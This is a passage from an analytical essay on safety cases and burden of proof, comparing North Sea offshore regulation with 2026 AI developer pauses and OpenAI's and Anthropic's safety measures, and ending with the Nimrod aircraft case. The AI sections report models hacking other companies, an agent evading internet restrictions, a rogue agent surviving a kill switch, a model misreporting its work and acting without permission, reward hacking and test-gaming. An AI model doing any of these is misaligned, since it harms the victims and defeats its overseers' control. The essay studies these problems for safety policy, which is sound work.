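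HSE argued that its indirect effect might be as large as its direct one, because companies that expected close questioning would fix problems before submitting a case. The costs partly support this. The major changes that HSE attributed to its objections cost between about £10,000 and £8 million each, so even at the highest price it would take almost 100 of them to account for the £780 million spent on new plant. Companies probably proposed most of that work themselves. Supporters of a reversed burden of proof would hope for this result, if the burden was the reason companies proposed the work.

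### How much of the spending the rule caused

The companies had started spending well before the 1992 regulations. Between 1988 and 1992, the 19 duty holders spent £465 million on emergency shutdown valves, which cut the flow of oil and gas from pipelines, because a separate 1989 regulation required the valves. That regulation specified what operators had to install and did not require a safety case. It led to £294 million of spending in 1990 alone, more than these companies spent on all safety-case plant changes in any later year. Once regulators know what needs fixing, a direct order can evidently get companies to spend at least as quickly as a safety case requirement can.

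The Aberdeen researchers estimated that the safety case regulations, excluding the valves, cost the whole industry between £1.19 billion and £1.36 billion up to the end of 1995, at 1995 prices. This was about half of the £2.3 billion to £2.6 billion that the industry spent on safety because of Piper Alpha and its aftermath. Many companies told the researchers that they found it very difficult to separate the cost of the regulations from the rest of this spending.

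The interviews show the same difficulty. Nine of the 21 companies said the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems, and ten of the other twelve named the Cullen report as the main influence. One manager called the arrival of the regulations a "happy coincidence", because the company was already changing. But Cullen had recommended safety cases two years before the regulations, so some of the early spending was preparation for a rule companies could foresee. Counting only what followed the regulations would miss that part of their effect.

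The evidence that the spending made workers safer is weaker. For each of the 13 installations, HSE multiplied the operator's estimate of a worker's annual risk of death by the number of workers. One platform, dating from 1978, held 155 people at a time, or about 310 counting those on leave. The operator estimated the risk at 3.9 in 1,000, which gives 1.2 expected deaths a year, and calculated that planned improvements would reduce it to 0.83 in 1,000, or about 0.26 deaths a year. Across all 13 installations, expected deaths fell from 4 to 1.19 a year, a reduction of about 70 per cent.

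Three old platforms accounted for 82 per cent of the reduction, and their owners were also rebuilding them for commercial reasons. The figures came from operators and their contractors, who were seeking acceptance of their safety cases, and the lower figures assumed that the operators would complete the planned work. HSE called this a potential reduction and warned that the regulations were unlikely to be its only cause. A year later, however, Baily cited the same evaluation as estimating that the safety case regime had already reduced individual risk by about 70 per cent.

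Surveys provide only opinions, which were mostly favourable. Among workers, 72 per cent said compulsory safety cases made them more confident that companies were managing or reducing the risks. But almost a quarter thought a safety case was a set of instructions from HSE, and over a fifth thought HSE wrote it. Duty holders could quantify less than £20 million in financial benefits up to 1995, although all of them said there were others they could not quantify.

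### Whether fewer leaks followed

Disasters like Piper Alpha are too rare to show whether a rule works, so Acheampong and colleagues looked at hydrocarbon releases, which are escapes of oil or gas that can start a fire or explosion, as one did on Piper Alpha. The records contain 4,294 releases between 1992 and 2012, about 215 a year. Of these, 192 were major, 2,003 significant and 2,099 minor.

The study used a Poisson regression, a standard method for analysing counts, on data from 1995 to 2011. It grouped installations by type, age, location and water depth, and assumed that the expected number of releases in a group was

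number of installations × e^(a + b × year + effects of the group's features).

The study estimated that releases per installation fell by 3.2 per cent a year (e^b = 0.968), or about 41 per cent over 16 years. The paper concludes that the decline reflects the commitment of companies and the regulator to the principles of the safety case regime.

The data can't support that conclusion. The regression begins in the year the default halt took effect, so we can't use it to compare safety cases with the detailed rules before them. It also has no control group, such as platforms in another country that kept the old rules. If equipment had been improving everywhere, the regression would have shown the same kind of trend.

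The trend is also sensitive to the choice of statistical model. Releases varied nearly four times as much as a Poisson model assumes, so the paper repeats the analysis with a negative binomial model, which allows for the extra variation. The next table gives both models' estimates of the annual change in releases.

| Added to the group's features | Poisson | Negative binomial |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −3.2% | −3.6% |
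| Oil price | −0.8% | −5.1% |
| Oil price and production | +2.1% | −2.9% |

Only the two estimates in the first row are statistically significant. Oil prices rose greatly over these years and British production fell after 1999, so it is hard to separate the effects of time, price and output in the regression. Once the regression includes the oil price, the Poisson estimate is compatible with anything from a fall of roughly 4 per cent a year to a rise of roughly 3 per cent. The regulations may still have worked, but the study can't rule out lower output as the explanation for any fall in leaks. Companies that pump less oil would probably have fewer leaks even if they took no more care.

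The year-by-year results also give little sign that accepted safety cases quickly reduced leaks, which would have meant a fall starting in the late 1990s. From 1996 to 2004 the adjusted release rate stayed within 8 per cent of its 1995 level. It then fell to 74 per cent of that level in 2006 and 58 per cent in 2008, but only the falls in 2008 and 2009 are statistically significant. In 2011 it rose to 4.7 times the 1995 level, an odd result that probably reflects a problem with the data or the model.

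The paper also converts the negative binomial trend into a 21 per cent reduction between 1995 and 2011, apparently by misreading a coefficient of −0.209 releases per year as a percentage. An annual fall of 3.6 per cent would compound to about 44 per cent over that period. The Poisson results list 1,020 observations, 486 of them zeros, but the degrees of freedom match a regression on only the other 534. Leaving out the zeros does no harm if they were groups with no installations, but if they were groups with installations and no releases, the regression excluded the safest groups.

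The number of releases may be a poor measure of the benefits. About half of what companies spent on plant between 1992 and 1995 went on refuges, living quarters, fire protection and escape. These protect people after a leak, so they could save many lives without preventing any releases. The regression also gives minor and major releases equal weight. Major releases did fall, from an average of 19 in 1997–98 to 3.6 in 2011–12, but these figures are not adjusted for falling production or anything else.

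### Maintenance under accepted cases

In 2004 HSE began a three-year inspection programme on asset integrity, which means keeping equipment safe and fit for its job. Drilling Contractor's *3 year study concludes industry needs stronger focus on asset integrity* traces poor asset integrity to the 1990s, when low oil prices and cost-cutting led companies to reduce their workforces and then their maintenance. Two workers died in 2002 because of integrity failures. Baily saw an early sign of the problem in 1996, when operators under pressure to cut costs were reconsidering some of the improvements they had promised in their safety cases.

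The inspectors concentrated on safety-critical elements, the parts of an installation that prevent a major accident or limit its effects. HSE's *Analysis of inspection reports from Asset Integrity Key Programme 3* describes how teams of three graded each topic red for a major failing, amber for an isolated failure or green for compliance. According to the trade site Offshore Technology, inspectors visited 40 per cent of about 250 platforms, and nearly 60 per cent of installations fell short on the physical state of their plant. SHP's *Asset integrity remains a challenge for offshore industry* (2009) reports backlogs of 26,000 hours of non-routine maintenance.

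All of these installations were supposed to run under accepted safety cases. Yet Taf Powell, writing about the programme's findings, reported that the industry poorly understood how worn equipment outside the safety-critical list could affect a major accident. Offshore's *Operators rebuked over safety procedures* (2007) adds that many senior managers underused their data on equipment condition or gave maintenance too low a priority.

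Maintenance might have been worse without safety cases, but the programme did not test this. It did show that a company could get its safety case accepted and then let the equipment described in it deteriorate. Baily had also warned that companies were tempted to treat acceptance as the end of a project, partly because onshore teams and consultants had written the cases and the consultants then left.

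Inspection seems to have helped. By 2009, SHP reported, the industry had made good progress on the condition of its plant, though it needed to do more to maintain it. The adjusted rate of releases also began to fall in 2005, during the inspections. Acheampong and colleagues had no data on inspections or on companies' maintenance spending, so they couldn't test whether either caused the decline. But the timing fits closer inspection better than it does the original acceptance of the safety cases.

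By 2018 some of the people who worked on safety cases were asking whether the documents still served their purpose. Thompson and Taylor (2018), in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date*, describe safety cases of more than 800 pages that most of the offshore workforce never reads. They blame this on the regulator's specialists each demanding detail on a different subject, and on rules that bring in matters such as room temperature and washbasins. The safety case rules grew from 17 separate regulations in 1992 to 41 in 2015.

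Thompson and Taylor are consultants in the field and offer professional opinion rather than data. They don't want to abolish safety cases, and they accept that writing one during an installation's design reduces the risk of major accidents. But they complain that companies now use safety cases to tick boxes, when the original purpose was to make companies question how they designed and ran their installations. If Thompson and Taylor are right, companies have returned to the compliance habit that Cullen's reforms were meant to break.

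HSE's 2020 review found much more support for the system. Most of the duty holders, safety representatives and inspectors who answered its surveys considered safety cases the most effective way to control major offshore hazards. But the three surveys received only 27, 17 and 14 responses, some partial, and the respondents had no similar system to compare it with.

### What carries over to AI

Offshore operators knew the main hazards before they wrote their first safety cases. Oil and gas could leak, catch fire and trap people. Companies could buy valves, gas detectors and fire protection against these hazards, so an assessor's question could lead to an order for equipment. AI developers have no comparable equipment to order for a model with dangerous abilities. The 80 per cent that offshore companies spent on plant is therefore a poor guide to how AI developers would divide their money. Much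 of AI safety researchers' output is also written test results and analysis, so an accountant would find it harder to separate real work from presentation than the Aberdeen researchers found it to separate spending on refuges from spending on reports.

Offshore regulators could also count leaks, which were clearly linked to disasters and happened often enough to show a trend. An AI regulator could require developers to report warning signs, such as a model getting round its safeguards, but it would first have to define them consistently. It would also need to know how much each model was used, just as the Aberdeen study needed the number of installations. A government could avoid one weakness of that study by collecting these figures before its AI rule takes effect.

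Inspectors can also visit an offshore installation, and its main equipment changes slowly. Equipment decayed through years of neglected maintenance on installations with accepted safety cases. A developer can alter a model's safeguards or supporting software in an afternoon, so an accepted safety case for an AI model might be out of date within weeks. Checks after acceptance would matter at least as much for AI, and they would have to be far more frequent.

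HSE also had trouble with the cases that operators had to submit while designing an installation. By March 1995 it had received 13, some of them too late for its comments to have much influence on the design. The details of a project emerge as it develops, so a case submitted early enough to influence the design almost always lacks detail. AI developers would face the same trade-off, because a case written before a large training run could still change the model but would contain no test results from it.

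## Whether AI developers put more into alignment when they must justify continuing

No known law made AI developers write safety cases in 2026, but OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily took on part of that burden. Both postponed training while they improved their safeguards, and moved people or computing power into that work. Their behaviour is a partial test of whether a duty to justify continuing leads developers to put more resources into alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended and respond to human oversight.

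KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists a series of security failures that came before the delay. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its AI had hacked into the startup Hugging Face, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in the startup's servers. Over the next two months, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed break-ins by their own models. OpenAI was also preparing Astra, a model that early evidence suggested might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework.

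### What an OpenAI training team has to show

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that continuing any frontier reinforcement learning (RL) run should require structured safety documentation. In RL, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the results, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. OpenAI calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star" and expects the rigour of aviation or nuclear power to be hard to match, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

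The guidelines don't cover use of a model by employees or the public, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out, so they differ from the deployment safety cases that Feakins, Habli and Morgan discuss in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Unlike an offshore operator's design-stage case, an RL team's case can include test results and still influence the outcome, because the team can stop training partway and test saved versions of the model.

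The fullest account of the documents' contents is 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The documents cover alignment training, containment and monitoring.

Under alignment training, the team has to reduce the chance that reinforcement learning itself teaches bad behaviour. Models sometimes "reward hack", or get a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task, so AI agents and human reviewers find and repair faulty tasks, and the team adjusts its graders to penalise the exploits. The team also tracks whether the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them, and sets thresholds at which this would block progress. The automated graders are not allowed to see the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem, because penalising suspicious reasoning could teach the model to hide it from the people monitoring for problems.

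Containment covers the sandboxes (closed environments) in which models run and the research systems around them. The team attacks these using saved versions of the model in training, to find ways out before the model does. It also keeps uneditable records of what agents do. The monitoring system must catch a high proportion of known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.

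The guidelines also change who decides whether a training run goes ahead. Somebody from another team writes a dissent that looks for holes in the safety case and estimates the risk separately, and the training team has to answer it. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any of them can veto the run, so it needs the consent of even the least convinced. If each of these three would approve a run 90 per cent of the time and they judged independently, all three would approve it 73 per cent of the time. They would probably all approve more often than that, since they work for one company and read the same file.

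In the payoff model, a good dissent gives real safety work a greater advantage over presentation work, because the dissenter has the time and expertise to tell them apart. OpenAI also makes the senior leader of a run answerable for its safety case in performance reviews. This matters because a burden on the company changes little if it doesn't affect the people who plan the training. Auditors get enough access to check the case. A newly found problem that undermines it, such as a security flaw, triggers a plan to pause all affected runs.

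Some of these procedures reverse the burden of proof for individual alarms. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes a system that alerts the safety, security and research teams when monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

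The company still decides whether its own case is good enough. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi thought the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully implemented them, but that even then they wouldn't be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worried about the habit of listing risks one by one, and wanted an attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. Sean Heelan, whom he quotes, wrote that OpenAI assumes reinforcement learning (RL) must happen and tries to limit incidents, when it should have to guarantee, before doing any RL, that it will not interfere with other people's systems.

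### What OpenAI had adopted by November

In September OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into effect. By 18 November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to employee use, and another before public release. It trained frontier models without live internet access, and had teams of its strongest models continually trying to break out. It monitored every internal use of frontier models that involved tools. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review its decisions, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

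OpenAI wrote that the new requirements slow its releases. Its main example is GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in the autumn. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also more likely to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI withheld the model and hoped to train its successors from the same base.

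Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision to withhold the model as part of the normal course of business, because the model wouldn't have been good for users. Although the decision looks like a developer failing its own safety case and returning to work on alignment, a company might withhold a model that misleads its customers no matter who had the burden of proof.

The November account also left open how freely employees could use the right to dissent. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. In the open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. In a statement reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*,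 OpenAI replied that the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The three dispute this. Whichever side is correct, the right to dissent in writing is worth little to employees who expect to suffer for using it.

### The time, staff and computing power that moved

OpenAI's August post and Amodei's essay of 30 November contain most of the available figures. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* and a shorter report by Asianet Newsable repeat Anthropic's figures. Every figure in the table comes from the company it describes.

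| Announced in 2026 | Company | Step | Size | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Paused RL on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | OpenAI |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Monitored RL training and tests that use tools, for models at or above a set capability | About 20% of the inference compute monitored | OpenAI |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January | At least six weeks | Mathur |
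| 30 November | Anthropic | Moved technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards | Dozens already, over 100 more under way | Mathur |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Found and fixed security issues in its internal systems | More than 18,000 | Mathur |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Began waiting before it uses a much more capable model to improve later ones | 14 days | Asianet Newsable |

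OpenAI also held back its largest planned RL run, which it restarted on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. In September it paused training on its most capable models again, after an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot.

The 20 per cent estimate covers only the inference that OpenAI monitors, where inference means running a model rather than adjusting it. Suppose a project uses 1,000 units of computing power, 400 of them for monitored inference. Monitoring would then add 80 units, or 8 per cent of the project's original total. The overhead also varies a lot between workloads. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company wouldn't pass the cost directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. For now, then, the developer bears the cost, much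 as it would under a default-halt rule.

Anthropic's staff moves are the strongest sign of a real shift. The first few dozen people came mainly from the teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining (the earlier stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text) and inference, and the next hundred include some senior technical leaders. Moving senior engineers off model development leaves fewer people to build models, whereas a company that hires new safety staff can keep building at the same speed. Amodei considered six weeks a substantial delay because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

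### Whether the burden caused the change

OpenAI's record before July suggests that the incidents mattered more than any principle that developers must prove safety. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times report, describes emails in which two employees warned top executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the workers, OpenAI added no security protocols. Months later its models attacked Hugging Face. Within weeks, the incident and the publicity had led the company to spend money on isolation and monitoring and to accept delays, though it had no new legal duty to do so.

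David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI until he resigned in the autumn, thinks the company generally fixes problems only once they emerge, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. He wanted it to learn from nuclear power and aviation, which developed their safety practices through accidents that killed thousands of people. He also cited a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent. That failure is a reason to test automatic pauses before anyone relies on them in a safety case.

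One of OpenAI's measures does look like the effect of a rule. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level, whether or not the company plans to release it. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached that level in hacking. It then extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools and required its strictest security for Astra workloads, many of which were still paused eleven days later. OpenAI acted on the possibility that Astra was at the Critical level, though nobody had shown that it was, as a developer would have to under a reversed burden of proof. But OpenAI made this judgement less than three weeks after it announced the Hugging Face attack, and it might have interpreted the same evidence less cautiously if the attack had not happened.

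Anthropic's delay fits the supporters' theory better. Amodei, its chief executive, said that the company had raised its standard in advance and that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. But Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations' systems earlier in the year. The company had also raised $81 billion in a stock market listing eleven days before the announcement, and Amodei was campaigning for legislation. The delay may have served the company's commercial or political interests as well as safety.

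Recruitment is another motive. In the same essay, which thezvi quotes, Amodei recalls asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He wrote that those companies took more interest in the practice after a few recruits had done so. Existing staff can also apply pressure. Korbak and colleagues count 394 OpenAI employees who signed a petition calling for slower frontier development. If safety practices help a company hire and keep scarce researchers, it has a reason to pay for them even without an assessor.

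Public pressure doesn't move every company equally, however. Meta disclosed its own model's break-in on 5 August, but later that month PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* described Meta as not slowing down, in contrast to OpenAI. A law would matter most for developers like Meta. The companies that volunteered in 2026 probably cared more about safety, or about looking safe, than the average company a law would bind, so their response likely overstates how readily others would comply in earnest.

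### Why containment came before alignment

Neither company has published how it divided its effort. Most of the measures they can count are for containment and monitoring. OpenAI's one spending figure is for monitoring, and it says its new isolation and network controls bring "great cost and delays to frontier research". For alignment, it lists better detection of unsafe behaviour in the models that assign rewards, more training in honesty, and work on reward hacking. It says it is investing "aggressively" in this work but gives no figure. Anthropic's 18,000 repairs, restricted computing clusters and replacement of outside software are all security work. Its improvements to RL tasks and pretraining data are alignment work, and the hundred-odd employees are spread across both. Security fixes are easier to count than research insights, so the imbalance may be smaller than it appears in the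 published numbers.

Containment and monitoring count as safety work because they lower risk if they function, but they don't change the model's goals. OpenAI says they came first because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". During research, it relies heavily on security and sandboxing instead. It relies more on alignment later, when more people and systems have access to the model.

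A developer facing a default halt would probably make the same choice. Continuing with the payoff model's invented figures, suppose permission to proceed is worth 100. Containment costs 10 and gives a 75 per cent chance of acceptance, while alignment research costs 40 and gives an 85 per cent chance. The expected payoff is then 65 for containment and 45 for alignment. Now suppose models become so good at escaping that the assessor accepts containment alone only 40 per cent of the time. Containment's expected payoff falls to 30, and alignment becomes the better investment. A rule would therefore push money towards alignment research mainly when the assessor stopped trusting containment.

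Whether the halt applies to training or to release matters for a similar reason. Developers can get a halt on training lifted by building a better sandbox, and the 2026 training pauses led largely to better sandboxes and monitors. A sandbox does little to make a model safe when it has to work on customers' computers. When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, the model's own honesty and restraint had fallen short, and the remedy was further training. This small amount of evidence suggests that lawmakers who want more alignment research would do better to require proof of safety before wide use than only before training, though a halt on release would do nothing about models that escape during training.

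Halting can also interrupt the alignment research it is meant to encourage, because researchers need to run advanced models to study them. In August OpenAI moved its safety and alignment workloads into the newly secured environments before other workloads, which suggests that the pause had interrupted some of them too. A default-halt rule would need an exception for such work, which would give developers a reason to describe other work as alignment.

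### Research that would help a developer pass

A developer that has to prove safety needs research that shows why a good record justifies confidence. The four outside organisations that signed agreements with OpenAI on 16 November are working on this problem. Their assessments are meant to complement OpenAI's safety cases, but thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that they have less than the employee-level access Altman pledged in September.

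One of the four, Apollo Research, is putting six people inside OpenAI for four months to test whether a model could be secretly working against the company. It breaks the question into four claims:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests and simulated attacks do not bring subversion out.
- Models have not attempted subversion while employees used them.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

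The last claim determines how much the third is worth. Suppose an assessor begins by thinking there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is subversive. Monitors watch it for months and find nothing. If d is the chance that they would have caught a subversive model, and they never raise false alarms, the remaining probability is

0.1 × (1 − d) / (0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − d)).

With d at 90 per cent, the clean record brings the risk down to about 1 per cent. With d at 30 per cent, the same record only brings it down to about 7 per cent. An assessor who insists on less than 2 per cent would accept the first model and refuse the second. To pass, the developer needs monitors that would catch subversion at least 82 per cent of the time, and research that raises d from 30 to 82 is worth as much to it as permission itself. (It gets nothing more for going from 82 to 95, the same stopping problem that Henry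 and Ottaviani found with drug trials.)

Making a model's reasoning inspectable is one way to raise d. OpenAI uses "monitorability" to mean how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that intends to cheat is more monitorable if it writes that intention down.

Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, could raise d without relying on what the model writes. OpenAI's monitoring already begins with detectors that read a model's internal activity as it produces each word or part of a word, and pass anything suspicious to investigators that take more resources to run. Goodfire, another of the four assessors, is sending interpretability researchers to analyse model internals and monitor training runs.

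Tests that predict behaviour would better support Apollo's second claim. A model that recognises a test can behave well just for the test, so its results are weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. The September guidelines therefore call for checking alignment tests against past behaviour and for stress tests of the worst case. They also require researchers to find the root cause of serious misbehaviour, for example by removing part of the training and seeing whether the behaviour still appears. Explaining why a model deceived people supports the case for its successor better than reporting a low count of deceptions.

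Under the ordinary burden of proof, where the authority must show that a model is dangerous in order to stop it, better monitors could hurt a developer by giving the authority evidence, while work on a model that nobody can interpret continues.

### Whether a rule would favour models that are easier to inspect

The reasoning of OpenAI's flagship model became harder to monitor in the year that the company began asking for safety cases. In early September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged this decline from the previous model to GPT-6 Astra, according to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*. OpenAI released Astra anyway that month. The decline did attract research, since Tomek Korbak, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed, had been working on its root cause.

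Developers adopted written reasoning because it made models better at mathematics and programming, not for the sake of safety. People could also read it, but that benefit lasts only while the most capable designs happen to be readable. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, says the three researchers had warned colleagues about possible new designs that could speed up progress but make models harder to understand or control. One of them, Mikita Balesni, publicly backed a proposal to avoid "neuralese", in which a model reasons in its own internal numbers instead of in words. In a post quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, he ranked the proposal "among the top things we should do as an industry".

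A default-halt rule, which requires developers to prove safety before continuing, could lead a developer to choose a readable model over a more capable but opaque one. Suppose releasing the readable model is worth 100 to the developer and releasing the opaque one is worth 130. If an authority has to prove danger, and each model has a 90 per cent chance of proceeding, the opaque model has an expected value of 117 and the readable one 90. If the developer has to prove safety, and the assessor accepts the readable model 80 per cent of the time and the opaque one 50 per cent, the readable model has an expected value of 80 and the opaque one 65. The developer would switch back to the opaque model if its chance of acceptance rose above about 62 per cent, or if its advantage in capability grew enough. The rule therefore favours inspectable designs only as long as assessors treat opacity as a serious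 gap in the evidence.

Anthropic has begun to apply something like this test to itself. According to Mathur, it assesses the safety and monitorability of significant algorithmic advances before building them into training. That is the right time to do it, because a company that has already trained an opaque model stands to lose a lot of money if the model is rejected. The best evidence that the check constrains Anthropic would be how often it has led the company to turn down a useful advance.

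OpenAI agrees that preserving monitorability requires an industry-wide commitment. Its 30 November proposal would make monitorability the first safety check developers must pass before exceeding shared capability thresholds, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary. The proposal does not specify the thresholds or how a developer would pass the check.

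A readable model can still be dangerous, and reasoning that looks clear may not be the reasoning that produced the action. If assessors rewarded tidy explanations, developers could train models to write them. OpenAI bans showing the chain of thought to graders to prevent this kind of training. Outsiders would also struggle to check a model's design. Anthropic's agreement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives METR's staff nearly the same access as an employee but excludes model architectures because of the risk of leaks.

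### The pause pledge that Anthropic dropped

The first frontier safety policies contained a mild form of default halt. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that they set conditions for stopping development and deployment if a developer's protections were insufficient. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. Anthropic loosened this commitment in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

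The reason for the new condition is competition. If one company stops and its rivals don't, another developer still builds the dangerous model, perhaps with less care, and the company that stopped has less influence over what follows. In the payoff model, a careful developer was better off avoiding a rule that applied to it but not to its rival. Amodei repeated part of this reasoning in November, when he wrote that authoritarian states must not build AI first. He added that he believed AI could be built safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it "ever came to believe differently".

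OpenAI had allowed for the same argument a year earlier. Under its 2025 framework, AINews reported, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though the company promised to check the facts rigorously first.

One objection is that a pause conditional on a lead applies only when pausing requires little sacrifice. The old pledge was valuable because it would have bound Anthropic when stopping required a large sacrifice, which is also when a company is most tempted to find reasons not to stop. thezvi replies that Amodei's November promise gives no reason to think Anthropic would notice that it could no longer build AI safely, or that it would then stop. Under a default halt, the work would stop even if nobody noticed. He also thinks Anthropic's strategy encourages both a race towards better practices and a race towards superintelligence.

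The six-week delay shows that a company without the old pledge can still hold back, but it doesn't settle the argument. In September thezvi judged that Anthropic had a clear edge over its rivals in its strongest models, so the delay may have come when the new policy would still allow a pause. Evidence that voluntary restraint survives competition would have to come from a company that was behind.

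The February change also shows why 2026 is a limited test. In the payoff model, a developer that avoided the rule lost nearly half the value of permission, but a company that has set its own burden of proof can avoid it by revising the policy, with some damage to its reputation. Both companies therefore faced only as much of a burden as they were willing to accept, which may be why neither had to choose between expensive alignment research and permanently giving up a model.

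## Safety cases written to persuade the assessor

A team can write a safety case to find out whether a system is safe or to persuade someone that it is, and the finished documents may look much the same. A team can drift from investigating to persuading without anyone intending to deceive. The drift often starts on the first page, where the team states its conclusion that the system is acceptably safe.

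Each later task then becomes a search for support. An engineer who finds a test result that backs one claim moves on to the next. A hazard that nobody can resolve stays on the list, marked as needing further work, because deleting it would be dishonest and solving it might take months. A reader who gets fifty pages on small hazards and half a page on the worst one may be impressed by the fifty pages. The developer has then spent money on presentation, even if everyone involved thought they were working on safety.

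### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 XV230, a Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF), caught fire after refuelling in mid-air over Afghanistan. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the wider causes, and his report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and entered a compartment containing a pipe that carried very hot air. BAE Systems, whose predecessors built the aircraft, responded that the cause "will never finally be determined" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*). However, British and American air safety investigators had confirmed the main conclusions of an earlier official inquiry, which also blamed escaped fuel and the pipe.

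Designers had created the danger in stages. They added the pipe in about 1969, an air-conditioning unit that drew on it in about 1979, and permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. If Haddon-Cave is right about the fuel, no part failed on the day, and the RAF had maintained and flown the aircraft correctly. Analysing the design was therefore the best chance of preventing the fire. Regulations of September 2002 required such an analysis, in the form of a safety case for every military aircraft.

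The Nimrod's safety case took from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost over £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE wrote the first two phases and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team wrote the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

BAE left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", including hazard H73, a fire started by the hot-air pipe, which was both. *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, a training firm's reprint of the review's executive summary, finds that BAE gave the impression at handover meetings in 2004 that it had finished the job, and deliberately did not disclose how much it had left open. The ministry's team had put a fairly junior person in charge and did not read BAE's reports carefully. QinetiQ signed off the work without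 reading any of the reports.

The ministry's team then graded the remaining unanswered hazards itself and called H73 "Tolerable", although nobody had brought it under control. Army Technology reported that the team leader later admitted that an explosion in the compartment had been graded "improbable", and that a higher grade would have called for further action.

The case also contained false statements about the aircraft. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* lists those relevant to the fire.

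| Claim in the safety case | What was true |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the compartment | The compartment had neither |
| The hot-air pipe was in use only while the engines started | Crews used it routinely throughout flights |
| Insulation kept the surface of the pipes cooler than the air inside | Some parts had no insulation, and elsewhere it had gaps or was in poor condition |
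| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times a year in 1988 and about once a fortnight by 2006 |

Simple arithmetic would have shown that the last claim was wrong. If the estimate applied to each coupling separately, each aircraft had 400 couplings, and the fleet flew 10,000 hours a year, the estimate would imply four leaks a year, whereas one leak a fortnight is 26 a year. The claim about fire suppression probably did more harm, because it gave readers a reason to stop worrying about fire in that compartment.

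Somebody who flew or serviced Nimrods could have corrected most of these errors. But nobody at RAF Kinloss, where the fleet was based, had any part in the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. The only computer terminal with full access to it was at a BAE site.

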